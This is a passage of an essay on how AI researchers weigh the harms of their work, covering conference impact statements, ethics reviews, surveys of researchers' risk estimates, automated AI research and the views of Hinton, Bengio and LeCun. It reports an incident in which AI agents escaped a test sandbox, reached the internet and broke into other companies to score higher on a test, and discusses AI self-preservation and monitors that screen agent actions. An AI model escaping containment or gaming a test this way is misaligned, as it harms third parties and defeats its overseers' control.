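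The code lists areas of particular concern: safety, security, discrimination, surveillance, deception and harassment, the environment, human rights, and bias. It rules out research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. Under the code, authors should release models with a high risk of misuse under safeguards, such as requiring users to agree to a code of conduct. Such safeguards can work for a model, but nobody can attach conditions to an idea, such as the cheaper training method, once it is in a paper.

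Unlike NeurIPS, ICML requires a separate impact statement at the end of every paper in 2026, outside the page limit. It supplies a text that authors may copy word for word if their work has only the usual consequences of advancing the field. The text mentions many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICML encourages authors to consider whether they have more to say, and warns that their statement will be visible if the paper is later flagged for ethics review.

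Most papers probably need no more than a stock sentence as their impact statement, and using one spares readers longer statements that are badly written. But the sentence is adequate only if advancing machine learning has familiar consequences, and people who worry about automated AI research worry about how fast the field advances. A paper that brings such automation closer could still qualify for the stock sentence, and researchers could probably use it in good faith.

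The main conferences on language processing, including EMNLP (the Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing), share a reviewing system called ACL Rolling Review. It requires a section on the work's limitations and rejects papers without one, but a section on ethics is optional. An ethics committee examines papers that reviewers flag. Authors must also complete a checklist, which includes a question on whether they discussed any potential risks. The instructions for that question cover harm when a technology works as intended, when it gives wrong results and when someone misuses it. This is broader than what most people mean by dual use, and it is the most thoughtful guidance of the three.

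Since EMNLP 2025, the organisers have published the completed Responsible NLP Checklists with accepted papers (ACL Rolling Review, *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*, 2025). In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) extracted 73,922 answers from the checklists of 3,214 papers. In the main track, 53 per cent of authors dismissed the question about risks. Some of those who answered "yes" pointed to a passage that discussed only technical limitations.

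Authors who answer "no" to a checklist question are supposed to explain why. Jinnath and Zhao looked at 2,074 such answers across all the questions, not only the one about risks, and found that 45 per cent had no explanation or one of ten words or fewer. Word counts are a rough guide, since a short explanation such as "Not applicable to our work" may be true. But 6 per cent of the checklists also contained contradictory answers, which suggests that some authors filled them in without much attention. The 2020 prediction that statements would become a formality seems to have been largely right.

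Anyone who thinks hard about these questions can still benefit from having to answer them. But the rules apply only to people who want to publish, so a frontier lab that finds a cheaper way to train models can avoid these forms by keeping the method secret.

### Review before the research begins

In 2020 researchers at Stanford University set up an Ethics and Society Review to get people to think about consequences earlier. Applicants to one of the university's main AI funding programmes had to go through the review before they could receive their money. Michael Bernstein and colleagues described it in a 2021 paper. Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2025), in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, quote its purpose as making reflection "a requirement to access funding".

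The review covers consequences that ethics boards leave out. Under federal rules in the United States, the boards that approve experiments on people should not consider the long-range effects of applying the results. A board could therefore examine how a team pays its volunteers, but not whether the finished system will put people out of work.

Applicants for research funding at Stanford wrote a short statement about the risks their project posed to society and how they would design it to reduce those risks. After the funder chose the strongest proposals, a panel from several disciplines read the statements for those projects. The panel could approve a project or send the researchers questions and suggestions. It considered 41 proposals in its first year. Its most common concerns were harm to minority groups, excluding people the research would affect, dual use, and data that didn't represent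 the population.

In a survey by Bernstein and colleagues, 58 per cent of researchers said that the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. They may have answered favourably because the panel had just approved their grants. Even so, this is much better evidence of changed research than anyone has found for conference statements, and it is believable because the review took place before the applicants had built anything.

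Researchers who are asked to consider the effects of their work early on also need help doing so. Prunkl and colleagues describe a British experiment in which grant applicants in nanoscience had to list the possible environmental, health and social effects of their projects. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety. Very few addressed the environment, nobody addressed future effects on society, and some later said they had felt "out of their depth". Those who looked beyond minor matters had brought in specialists from other fields. Such expertise may also explain why Stanford's panel had more success.

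The panel asked about risks to society in general, so it could have asked about speculative transitions, but these weren't among its common concerns. It would also have faced Collingridge's dilemma. When the team with the cheaper training method applied for money, they might have had only a hunch that models learn little from some of their training text. The panel would have had to judge the consequences of a method that nobody had yet shown to work. It could have asked the team to return with results, but by then they would already have had their grant.

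Companies don't need the university's money, so someone inside them has to raise the question of harm. Deng and colleagues (two Microsoft employees and an intern there) interviewed 25 researchers at various companies. They found that four things affected whether people considered harm: how their research group dealt with product teams, how much their employer prized speed, what they thought "societal impact" meant, and whether the company gave them any support. Interviews with academics have found a similar lack of training and incentives.

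Deng and colleagues worked with those 25 people and 16 specialists in impact assessment and responsible computing to design a form that takes researchers through a project's possible effects and what they could do about them. Fifteen research interns at a large American technology company then tried it for a week. Unlike a conference statement, the form can help while there is still time to change the project. A week's trial with interns can show whether people understand the questions, but not whether a company would cancel or delay anything because of the answers, and interns are badly placed to insist. A researcher could use the form to think about automated AI research, but the interviewees mainly had difficulty with effects much closer to their products.

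### Hendrycks and Mazeika's questions

In 2022 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Mantas Mazeika, then a doctoral student, published *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, the main attempt to make authors think about speculative transitions. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, a danger to humanity's survival or long-term future. The paper ends with a sheet of questions for authors.

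Hendrycks and Mazeika noted that capabilities research and alignment research overlap. More capable models often do better on safety tests, so a researcher can improve safety by making models more capable, and can describe almost any advance as safety work. They argued that this isn't good enough if the danger comes from very capable systems, and that a project should be judged by whether it improves safety more than one would expect from the gain in capability alone.

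The first part of the sheet covers how the work would reduce the risk. Authors have to name the hazard and describe a future situation in which their research could prevent a sudden, large loss of life. They also have to say whether the approach depends on people being reliable, and whether it would make a system less useful, since companies under competitive pressure may then abandon the approach.

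The second part is about the balance between safety and capabilities. In one question, authors have to describe a way their work might hasten dangerous AI, which they can't do by listing benefits, as they could in a NeurIPS statement. Another question is whether the work helps research towards any of a long list of general abilities, including efficiency, planning and recursive self-improvement. The team with the cheaper training method would have to say yes. They would then have a reason to ask whether AI systems would use the cheaper experiments to improve their successors, a question they could easily have missed at a conference.

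Authors can fill in the sheet at any stage, but it would be most useful before the work starts. Hendrycks and his collaborators completed it for several of their own papers, but they had written most of these to improve safety. No study seems to have examined whether the questions have ever made anyone drop or change a project. NeurIPS, ICML and the language-processing conferences do not include the questions in their 2026 rules.

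A conference would have trouble using the sheet as it stands. It lists so many general abilities that most machine learning papers would involve at least one of them, including many harmless papers. Reviewers couldn't look closely at them all, and would need a way to tell a small gain in efficiency from one that halves the cost of training.

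## What surveys, interviews and papers show about researchers

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) examines the 100 most cited NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, all published before NeurIPS asked authors to write about harm in 2020. A team of six read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence and noted every quality that the authors presented as desirable.

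Of the 100 papers, 98 didn't mention any possible harm. One mentioned harm in passing and one discussed it. Hecht and colleagues had complained that computing researchers advertised benefits and ignored harms, but most of these papers mentioned neither. Sixty-eight papers named no need outside research that the work might meet, and only four made a rigorous case that it would meet one. Researchers recommended their work for its performance (96 papers), its applicability to many problems (89), its efficiency (84) and its novelty (77). Birhane and colleagues looked for values taken from ethical principles and found that no paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons.

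Pairs of readers independently checked 40 per cent of the papers. They agreed well about whether a paper mentioned harm but only moderately about which values it contained, so the figure of 98 is more reliable than the exact ranking of values. But the most cited papers aren't typical. Many introduce general methods with no single use, and conferences limit the length of papers. An author who thought about harm but left it out would also be counted the same as one who never thought about it.

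Kalluri and others studied research on computer vision, which gets information from images and video, and the patents that cite it. They analysed more than 40,000 papers and patents from three decades. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023), revised and published in *Nature* in 2025, reports that most of the documents they read in detail described ways to extract data about people. Inventors had used computer-vision research in more than 11,000 surveillance patents. The number of papers that led to such patents rose more than fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. The documents often hid how much surveillance was involved, for example by calling people "objects".

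These figures need careful interpretation because inventors cite papers for background as well as for methods, and many patents never become products. Systems that extract data about people also include those that brake a car when they detect a pedestrian. Some of the increase came from the field publishing far more papers in the 2010s than in the 1990s. Even so, when an institution, country or branch of the field had papers that led to patents, most of those papers usually led to surveillance patents. Someone who works on recognising faces or tracking people should be able to foresee that the work could be used for surveillance.

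### Interviews with computer scientists

For *That's important, but*, Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computer scientists at ten North American research universities to learn what researchers think about but leave out of their papers. Half were professors and half doctoral students or postdocs. Nine worked mainly in AI, and the rest in fields such as security and accessibility. All of them did applied research that had led, or could lead, to systems for the general public, so none could say that their work had no practical uses.

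The interviewees generally thought it important to consider unintended consequences, but they rarely did so. They lacked an established method, and their careers depended on publishing quickly. Some methods do exist, such as card packs that prompt designers to ask whom a product might affect, and short fiction that some researchers write about a technology's future. But many of these tools were made for product designers, and people have often assumed the tools work instead of testing them.

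To avoid embarrassing anyone, the interviewers began by explaining that the topic was fairly new to computer science, and they asked about colleagues' habits as well as the interviewee's own. This probably made it easier for interviewees to admit neglect, but it also gave them an excuse. The study can be used to identify obstacles but not to estimate how common each one is, because the interviewers spoke to only 20 people, whom they had picked for variety.

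Do and colleagues also warn that the phrase "unintended consequences" is imprecise. In 1936 the sociologist Robert Merton wrote about *unanticipated* consequences, which is narrower, because people can anticipate a harm without intending it. A company that sells a surveillance camera may not intend for a stalker to use it, but it could easily have predicted that one would. Using "unintended" for both anticipated and unanticipated harms makes it easier to excuse negligence and recklessness.

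In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues wrote in *Nature Machine Intelligence* about the possible misuse of AI
 at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that uses it to look for new medicines. A Swiss government laboratory had invited the company to speak about how its technology might be misused, at a conference on chemical and biological weapons. "The thought had never previously struck us," they wrote. While preparing the talk, the researchers found that their software could propose thousands of toxic compounds, including known chemical weapons.

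The researchers were experts on toxicity who had spent years trying to predict it so that drugs would be safe. They had also worked on Ebola and nerve poisons without becoming alarmed. Because they worked with computers rather than chemicals, they assumed security was other people's concern.

The discovery was less dangerous than it may sound. The researchers didn't make any of the compounds, some of the predictions may have been wrong, and producing a chemical weapon is much harder than designing one. But it's difficult to say whether they had been negligent. If the standard is what a typical colleague would have foreseen, and no colleague had considered misuse either, then nobody in the field was negligent. It seems fairer to include specialists in related fields. Arms-control specialists had thought of the danger, which is why they sent the invitation, and one conversation with them was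 enough for the researchers to see it. Since 2022, anyone building a similar tool has had a published warning.

### How likely researchers think disaster is

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers who had published papers at leading conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that 738 people took part in 2022 (17 per cent of those contacted) and 2,778 in 2023 (15 per cent).

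In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, respondents gave probabilities, adding up to 100 per cent, for five possible long-run effects of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. The effects ranged from extremely good to extremely bad, such as human extinction. Most respondents then answered one of three more direct questions, assigned at random.

| What respondents judged in 2023 | Share who gave it at least a 10% chance |
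|---|---|
| The long-run effect of such machines is extremely bad | 38% |
| AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 41% |
| The same, because people can't control AI | 51% |

The last row shows how much wording matters. The median answer was 10 per cent for extinction through loss of control of AI and 5 per cent for extinction from AI by any route, even though the second includes the first and so can't be less likely. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but naming a cause apparently made extinction seem more likely. A few very worried people also raise the averages. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2 per cent on the general question, more than three times the median.

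Wording affected dates even more. Respondents gave machines a 50 per cent chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but they gave machines the same chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116. These are nearly the same event, since occupations consist of tasks. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which the public's estimates of the risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. AI researchers are more used to numbers and wording may sway them less, but the 5 per cent figure is still only a rough estimate.

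Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined an invitation to take the survey in 2023 after reading the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes his complaint that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". This is a reasonable objection to the three direct questions, but it applies less well to the one with five outcomes, which offered as many good futures as bad ones. On that question, 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad, but more than a third gave the worst outcome at least a 10 per cent chance.

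Surveys by other teams have produced lower figures. A 2019 survey went to 2,652 authors from NeurIPS and ICML, and 524 replied. Their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 2 per cent. In a 2022 survey of researchers in language processing, 36 per cent agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Only about 5 per cent of researchers in the field took part.

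The share of respondents to the AI Impacts surveys who wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research rose from 49 per cent in 2016 to 68 per cent in 2022 and 70 per cent in 2023. They were less sure that they should do this research themselves. In 2023, respondents were given a summary of Russell's argument that an advanced machine will do what people ask for and not what they want, and 54 per cent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But they didn't generally think that working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems in AI. Only about 10 per cent of respondents said they had thought extensively about how smarter-than-human AI would affect society.

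### What worries them most

In the summer of 2024, researchers at University College London surveyed AI researchers about their values, hopes and fears. They published the first results as *Visions, values, voices* (2025). More than 4,000 people took part, according to *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* by Ananya Karanam, a member of the team. Asked to name, in their own words, the one thing about AI that most worried them, 3 per cent named existential risk. Karanam concluded that most researchers aren't preoccupied with extinction.

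The figure inspired the headline of Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), but it doesn't show that so few are worried. Someone who gives extinction a 10 per cent chance may still name a different worry that seems nearly certain. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 86 per cent thought that false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern. If each of them could name only one worry, many would presumably choose that. Both results can be right, because the London team measured which worry comes first and AI Impacts measured how likely people think a particular disaster is.

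The difference still affects what researchers do. Someone whose main worry is deepfakes may look for ways to detect fake videos and never ask whether a cheaper training method would speed up automated AI research.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field tried to find out why researchers' estimates of P(doom), slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, differ so widely. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written NeurIPS papers, and 111 replied. They tended to fall into two camps. One saw AI as a tool that will have no goals of its own and that its owners can always switch off. The other expected sufficiently advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself and gain control.

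Members of the first camp knew less about research on AI safety. For example, 63 per cent of all respondents knew nothing of "instrumental convergence" beyond perhaps the name. This is the idea that an AI system would seek certain things, such as staying switched on, whatever its final goal. (Field's abstract says that only 21 per cent had heard of the idea, which contradicts the paper's own table.)

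Field suggests that teaching people the basic concepts would help, but the survey can't show that unfamiliarity with them makes people less worried, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Field also sent the survey to members of a safety fellowship, who are both well informed and worried. Including them would strengthen the correlation between knowledge and worry even if the two were unrelated among everyone else.

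Of Field's respondents, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 42 per cent agreed that human-level AI, which Field defined as AI better at science than the best scientists, was too far away to be worth worrying about. These add up to 119 per cent, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. They may have been thinking of risks that don't depend on human-level AI. It is also easy to agree that researchers in general should be concerned, because agreeing doesn't oblige anyone to do anything.

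### Automated AI research

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts asked survey respondents about a version of Good's argument for an intelligence explosion: if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress might become more than ten times as fast within five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. Horvitz and Selman's panel had reported "overall skepticism" in 2009, so opinion had probably shifted well before ChatGPT. But when asked directly for probabilities, respondents gave only a 10 per cent chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of matching them.

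For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier labs, and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

Many researchers expected AI to become very good at writing code, then take over parts of research, and finally run whole projects. They disagreed about how soon this would happen, and academics were more doubtful about explosive growth than lab researchers. One professor predicted that people would eventually become the bottleneck and that "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means."

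Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear view on whether companies would release models capable of accelerating AI research, half expected companies to keep them for internal use and only four expected a public release. The most common reason given for keeping them internal was that a public model would help competitors. Some also thought that scarce computing power would be worth more to a company's own researchers than to its customers. Keeping models internal would make outside scrutiny harder, and almost all the interviewees favoured making companies disclose more. They were split on whether governments should set "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response if crossed.

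The 25 participants are not a representative sample of the field. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about one in seven accepted. They found ten of the 25 through personal contacts, including contacts from a training programme in alignment research. They found the other 15 through published papers and conference workshops on subjects such as self-improving models. Twenty of the 25 named automation as a top risk, so at least ten of these 15 did. Some of these people criticised the idea, but others were helping to build such systems.

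Forecasts were changing quickly in 2025 and 2026. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites an August 2025 study in which METR asked experts and people with strong forecasting records about "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms. They gave an 8 to 20 per cent chance that its growth rate would triple by 2029. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. Anthropic would benefit if investors believed this, but only five months later METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

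Researchers also seem to have become more willing to slow down. In 2023, 35 per cent of respondents to AI Impacts said slower progress over the next five years would make them more optimistic about humanity's future, while 39 per cent preferred faster progress. According to Tech Brew (2025), about 40 per cent of respondents to the London survey the next year disagreed with developing AI as quickly as possible, and 29 per cent agreed. But in a survey of 475 people that AAAI published in March 2025, 70 per cent opposed halting research on human-level AI until people could fully control it. By November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, according to Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026).

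These surveys asked different questions, so the difference between their figures doesn't reliably measure how much opinion changed. "Slowing or stopping" also combines people who want slightly more time for testing with people who want to end the work. But the direction of the change is plausible, given how much AI improved over those three years, and it is consistent with the employees' petition of the same year.

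### Why so little of this concern appears in papers

Researchers were probably already worried before the 2018 and 2019 papers that Birhane and colleagues read. In the 2016 survey, researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML gave a median estimate of 5 per cent for the chance of an extremely bad outcome. The most cited papers from the same two conferences in 2018 and 2019 still hardly mentioned harm of any kind.

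Researchers can sometimes reasonably leave possible harms out of a paper. A 5 per cent chance of disaster is an estimate about AI as a whole, and a paper that improves one algorithm changes that chance very little, so its author could sensibly say nothing about extinction. Leaving surveillance out of a paper on tracking people through a crowd is harder to justify.

Surveys may also exaggerate how worried researchers are, if worried people are more likely to answer. With a 15 per cent response rate, the true share of researchers who give an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 per cent chance could in principle be anywhere from 6 to 91 per cent. Self-selection can have a large effect: when the organisers of the public event at Harvard asked their audience a version of the general AI Impacts question, the median answer fell between 40 and 60 per cent. But AI Impacts revealed little about the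 subject in its invitations and paid people to take part, and most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. Self-selection therefore probably makes the gap look only somewhat wider than it is. It can't explain why papers are silent, because Birhane and colleagues could read the papers without researchers agreeing to take part.

Incentives explain researchers' neglect of consequences better than lack of training or distance from applications does. Reviewers reward performance and novelty, a paragraph about harm takes up limited space, and Do's interviewees felt pressure to publish quickly. The 2020 NeurIPS rule provides a rough test. When the conference required authors to discuss consequences and gave them extra space, about nine in ten wrote something, although they had no more training than the year before and their work was no closer to being used. Most of them could therefore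 have written about consequences earlier.

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which reports on the 2019 survey of 524 researchers, argues that people close to the technology are well placed to notice new risks. A strong majority of the researchers surveyed wanted institutions to review work for possible harms before publication. But when in 2020 NeurIPS required authors to write a statement assessing the consequences of their own papers, most respondents to Abuhamad and Rheault's small survey spent less than two hours on it.

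Lack of training may account for some of this shallowness. If a third of Field's respondents knew little or nothing about the alignment problem, they could hardly write well about it. But the drug researchers already had the knowledge they needed and just lacked someone to ask them the question. A colleague from another field can do that over lunch, which takes much less time than a course in ethics.

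Academics are also far removed from most uses of their work. Other researchers usually adopt an idea first, and a company may turn it into a product years later. This makes particular harms harder to predict, but the surveillance patents show that research in a field can repeatedly be put to the same kind of use. Researchers who don't know how their own work might be used can at least look up how similar work has been used.

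Finally, many researchers may believe that addressing AI's risks is someone else's responsibility. In late 2025, 272 AI experts took part in a Delphi study, in which people give their views over several rounds and can revise them after seeing the group's answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing much changed. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts assigned most of the responsibility for addressing these risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

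That is a sensible view of who should fix the problems. A professor can't regulate an industry, and a computer vision specialist may be right to leave alignment research to people who are better at it. But others may not notice what a particular project could do, since the professor may be the only person who knows that a new method works better on faces than on anything else.

None of these explanations fits the lab researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed. At least six of the eleven who worked or had worked at frontier labs called automated AI research one of the most urgent risks. They had thought about it, understood the technology, and worked for the kind of company that the Delphi experts held responsible. Those who are still helping to automate AI research can't say they failed to notice the danger. If the risk is unreasonable, they are being reckless, and an ethics course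 or a better form wouldn't change that.

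## Regret and the reply that someone else would do it, 2015 to 2026

In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, then at Google, explained why he kept working on a technology he expected people to misuse. He had just given the main talk at a Royal Society meeting in London, where Nick Bostrom also spoke. According to the New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), Hinton said afterwards that he thought political systems would use AI "to terrorize people", and Bostrom asked why, in that case, he was doing the research. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but "the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

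Hinton was echoing Oppenheimer, who had said that scientists go ahead with anything "technically sweet" and argue afterwards about what to do with it. Hinton saw losing control of AI as a more distant problem, and didn't expect human-level AI before 2070. When the reporter asked whether people could control such a system, he said that less intelligent things don't have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

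In May 2023 Hinton left Google to speak freely about the risks, which now seemed much closer. He told *The New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work, and the newspaper reported that he no longer quoted Oppenheimer (McNicoll, *Geoffrey Hinton*). By then, according to Fortune (2023), he instead consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have".

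By December 2025 Hinton had come to distinguish two kinds of regret, as Sun (2025) reports in *Hinton Says He Feels A Bit of Regret but Not Guilt*. He said he felt no guilty regret, the kind people feel when they knew at the time that they were doing wrong. He had expected AI to be mainly good, "wasn't very aware of the risks", and would do the same again with the same knowledge. He regretted only that AI was arriving faster than expected, perhaps too fast for people to learn to live with it. He added that without Newton or Einstein physics would have been held back for a long time, but that without him AI "might have been delayed a week or two".

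The distinction is sound, but Hinton's account of what he knew fits the 1980s better than 2015. By 2015 he had noticed at least one serious risk, oppression by governments, and carried on. He wasn't negligent, because he hadn't overlooked the risk. He was reckless only if the risk was unreasonable, and he could have argued that better medicine and education justified it. He has been harder on himself about loss of control. In *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded when he received the Nobel Prize in December 2024, he said he had always assumed superintelligence was a long way off and could wait, and wished he had thought about it sooner. Most of his colleagues had made the same assumption.

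The estimate of a week or two is probably too modest. Several people independently invented backpropagation, the method by which neural networks learn from their errors, which Hinton helped make famous in 1986. But in the Nobel interview he recalled that almost everybody in computer science had considered neural networks nonsense, and that journals wouldn't publish work on them. Somebody who works on an unpopular idea for decades is hard to replace, because few others want to do it. In 2026 thousands of people wanted to work at frontier labs, so Hinton's excuse that someone else would have done the work is more plausible coming from a lab employee than from him.

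He has not asked people to give AI up. Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), an account of an interview from October 2026, reports that he thought AI development wouldn't stop and was too useful to reject. He wanted companies to prove that a frontier model is safe before releasing it, as drug companies must with a new medicine, and thought there might be only a year or two left to set this up. He also described giving GPT an idea for an algorithm that he'd had thirty years earlier. It designed an experiment, ran the code and reported the results within minutes, where he would have needed about a week. Hinton was 78 and evidently still found discovery sweet. (He was also, on a very small scale, automating AI research.)

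That same month, he joined some 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, according to *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026).

### Bengio's change of mind

Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yann LeCun. He has been more critical of his own past. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), he explained that for most of his career he didn't think about dual use, because his results seemed so far from human abilities and the work was only academic. He had come to believe this was "wrong and short-sighted".

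ChatGPT changed Bengio's mind, but Time reports that he needed all winter and much of the spring of 2023 to adjust. He compared the experience to believing you had acted well all your life and then hearing that you had been building a bomb. When a BBC headline said that he felt "lost" over his life's work, Bengio denied saying so and wrote the essay to explain what he had meant.

Three years later, in an open letter to the researchers he had trained, Bengio (2026) was blunter about the years before ChatGPT. He wrote that he had played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the thought that his work might do harm. He called this motivated reasoning, "believing what I needed to believe" to keep doing work he loved. He had told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that other people would find a remedy in time.

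This is close to one of Feinberg's kinds of negligence, in which people avoid seeing how big a risk is, though Bengio doesn't seem to have done so deliberately. The drug researchers whose software could design poisons changed their minds after one invitation to think about misuse, but Bengio had heard the arguments for years and signed the open letter of 2015. So a colleague's question over lunch may not be enough if a researcher's career depends on the answer. It would help to ask someone who has nothing to lose from an unwelcome answer.

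Bengio then changed the focus of his work, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that aims to build AI that is safe by design. It plans to build a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no goals of its own. Developers could use the system to screen an AI agent's actions and block any with too high an estimated chance of causing serious harm. The plan depends on good estimates in unfamiliar situations, where they are hardest to make. In October 2026 Bengio announced that Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to the work.

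Yoshua Bengio doesn't think research will be enough. RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026) reports that he also wanted international safeguards similar to the controls on nuclear weapons.

### LeCun's reasons for not worrying

LeCun looked at the same evidence and concluded there was little to regret. He led AI research at Meta until the end of 2025, when he left to start a company. Protothema quotes him as saying that AI "may actually save humanity from extinction".

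He has given several reasons over the years. He says language models learn mainly from text and have a poor grasp of the physical world, so in some ways a house cat is cleverer. He expects human-level AI to need a different design, and thinks nobody can make a machine safe before knowing how it will work. He also argues that intelligence doesn't bring a desire for power. In his view, people want to dominate each other because they evolved as social animals, and engineers have no reason to build that desire into a machine. He expects AI to become safe the way jet engines did, through years of testing and improvement. He opposes strict controls on research partly because they could leave a few companies in charge of the technology.

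The first reason now looks the weakest. Language models write most of the code at a leading AI company, and they can help to automate AI research without knowing how to work in a kitchen. The second reason also looks weaker than it did. Axios describes how OpenAI's agents escaped from a locked test environment in July 2026, reached the internet and broke into at least two other companies. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, and they did not need a desire for power to do any of this.

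The same incident partly supports LeCun's comparison with jet engines, because the failure was small enough to learn from. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had to pause its own training because of it. Engineers can keep learning this way as long as the failures stay small. LeCun may be badly wrong about the danger, but he has considered it in public for years.

### The statements of 2023 and 2025

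The three prizewinners also differed over whether to sign the Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023, which proposed a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. AI labs would use that time to agree on safety rules that outside experts would check, and governments would impose a pause if the labs refused. Bengio signed the letter, but Hinton didn't. Fortune (2023) reports that Hinton called a pause "utterly unrealistic", although he thought the danger close enough that people should be working very hard on it.

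In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement included no particular action, so the company heads could sign it and continue building AI.

The Future of Life Institute's more demanding statement of October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that people could do it safely and keep control, and the public strongly supported going ahead. Hinton and Bengio signed it, but the heads of the three companies did not. LeCun signed none of these documents.

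### Fifty-three minutes

Hinton's excuse relies on replaceability, the claim that if one person declines to take a job or make a discovery, someone else will do so with much the same result. An invented example shows how small one person's effect can be. A company has 1,000 researchers who contribute equally to a one-year project. One of them turns the job down, and the company hires someone who is 10 per cent less productive. The team now does the work of 999.9 people, which delays the project by about one ten-thousandth of a year, or 53 minutes.

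The choice could still matter. Suppose the finished technology might kill all eight billion people alive, and each extra year of preparation would lower the chance of this by one percentage point. Then an extra 53 minutes would lower it by one in a million, which would save 8,000 lives on average.

Delay can also cause deaths. If the technology would lead to medicines that save five million people a year, getting them 53 minutes later would mean about 500 more deaths. Whether the researcher does good by refusing therefore depends on how much the delay helps, as the table shows. All the table's figures are invented.

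| What a year's delay does to the chance of catastrophe | Average deaths from catastrophe after 53 minutes' delay | Deaths from later medicines | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers it by 1 percentage point | 8,000 fewer | 500 more | 7,500 fewer |
| Lowers it by 0.05 points | 400 fewer | 500 more | 100 more |
| Raises it by 1 point, because a careless rival catches up | 8,000 more | 500 more | 8,500 more |

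So a researcher can be sure that their effect is tiny and still not know whether it is good or bad.

Multiplying small chances by enormous stakes can mislead people, but the calculation here is better supported than the fears about the Large Hadron Collider. The one-in-a-million chance is one person's share in changing a risk that many AI researchers put at several per cent or more, rather than a guess about whether a strange disaster could happen at all. Anyone who thinks the whole risk is negligible can ignore that share too.

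Researchers don't contribute equally to real projects. One with a rare idea might speed up the work by months, but an extra researcher might not speed it up at all if the team is mostly waiting for computing power. At a company where AI writes most of the code, a researcher's replacement might be an AI system.

It also matters what the researcher does instead. Suppose they join a safety research field of 100 equally productive people, and nobody else would have taken the place. The field then gets about 1 per cent more done each year. That is more than three and a half days of the whole field's work, roughly a hundred times the delay they caused by leaving. Someone who really believes they are replaceable in their present job has a good reason to look for one that nobody else would fill.

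People can easily misjudge whether someone else would do their work if they stopped. In 1939 the French and American physicists studying fission each wrongly assumed that they had many competitors. The belief that others would do the work is comfortable for anyone who wants to carry on, but it can also be correct. In the summer of 2022 Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, and held it back partly because it feared starting a race. The race began anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

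The team with the cheaper way to train AI models should ask how long it would take somebody else to find the method. If another laboratory is three months behind, publishing gives the world the method three months early, and the team should weigh the good and harm of those three months, not of everything anyone ever does with it. If nobody else is working on the idea, the team may be responsible for years of good and harm.

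### Small parts in large harms

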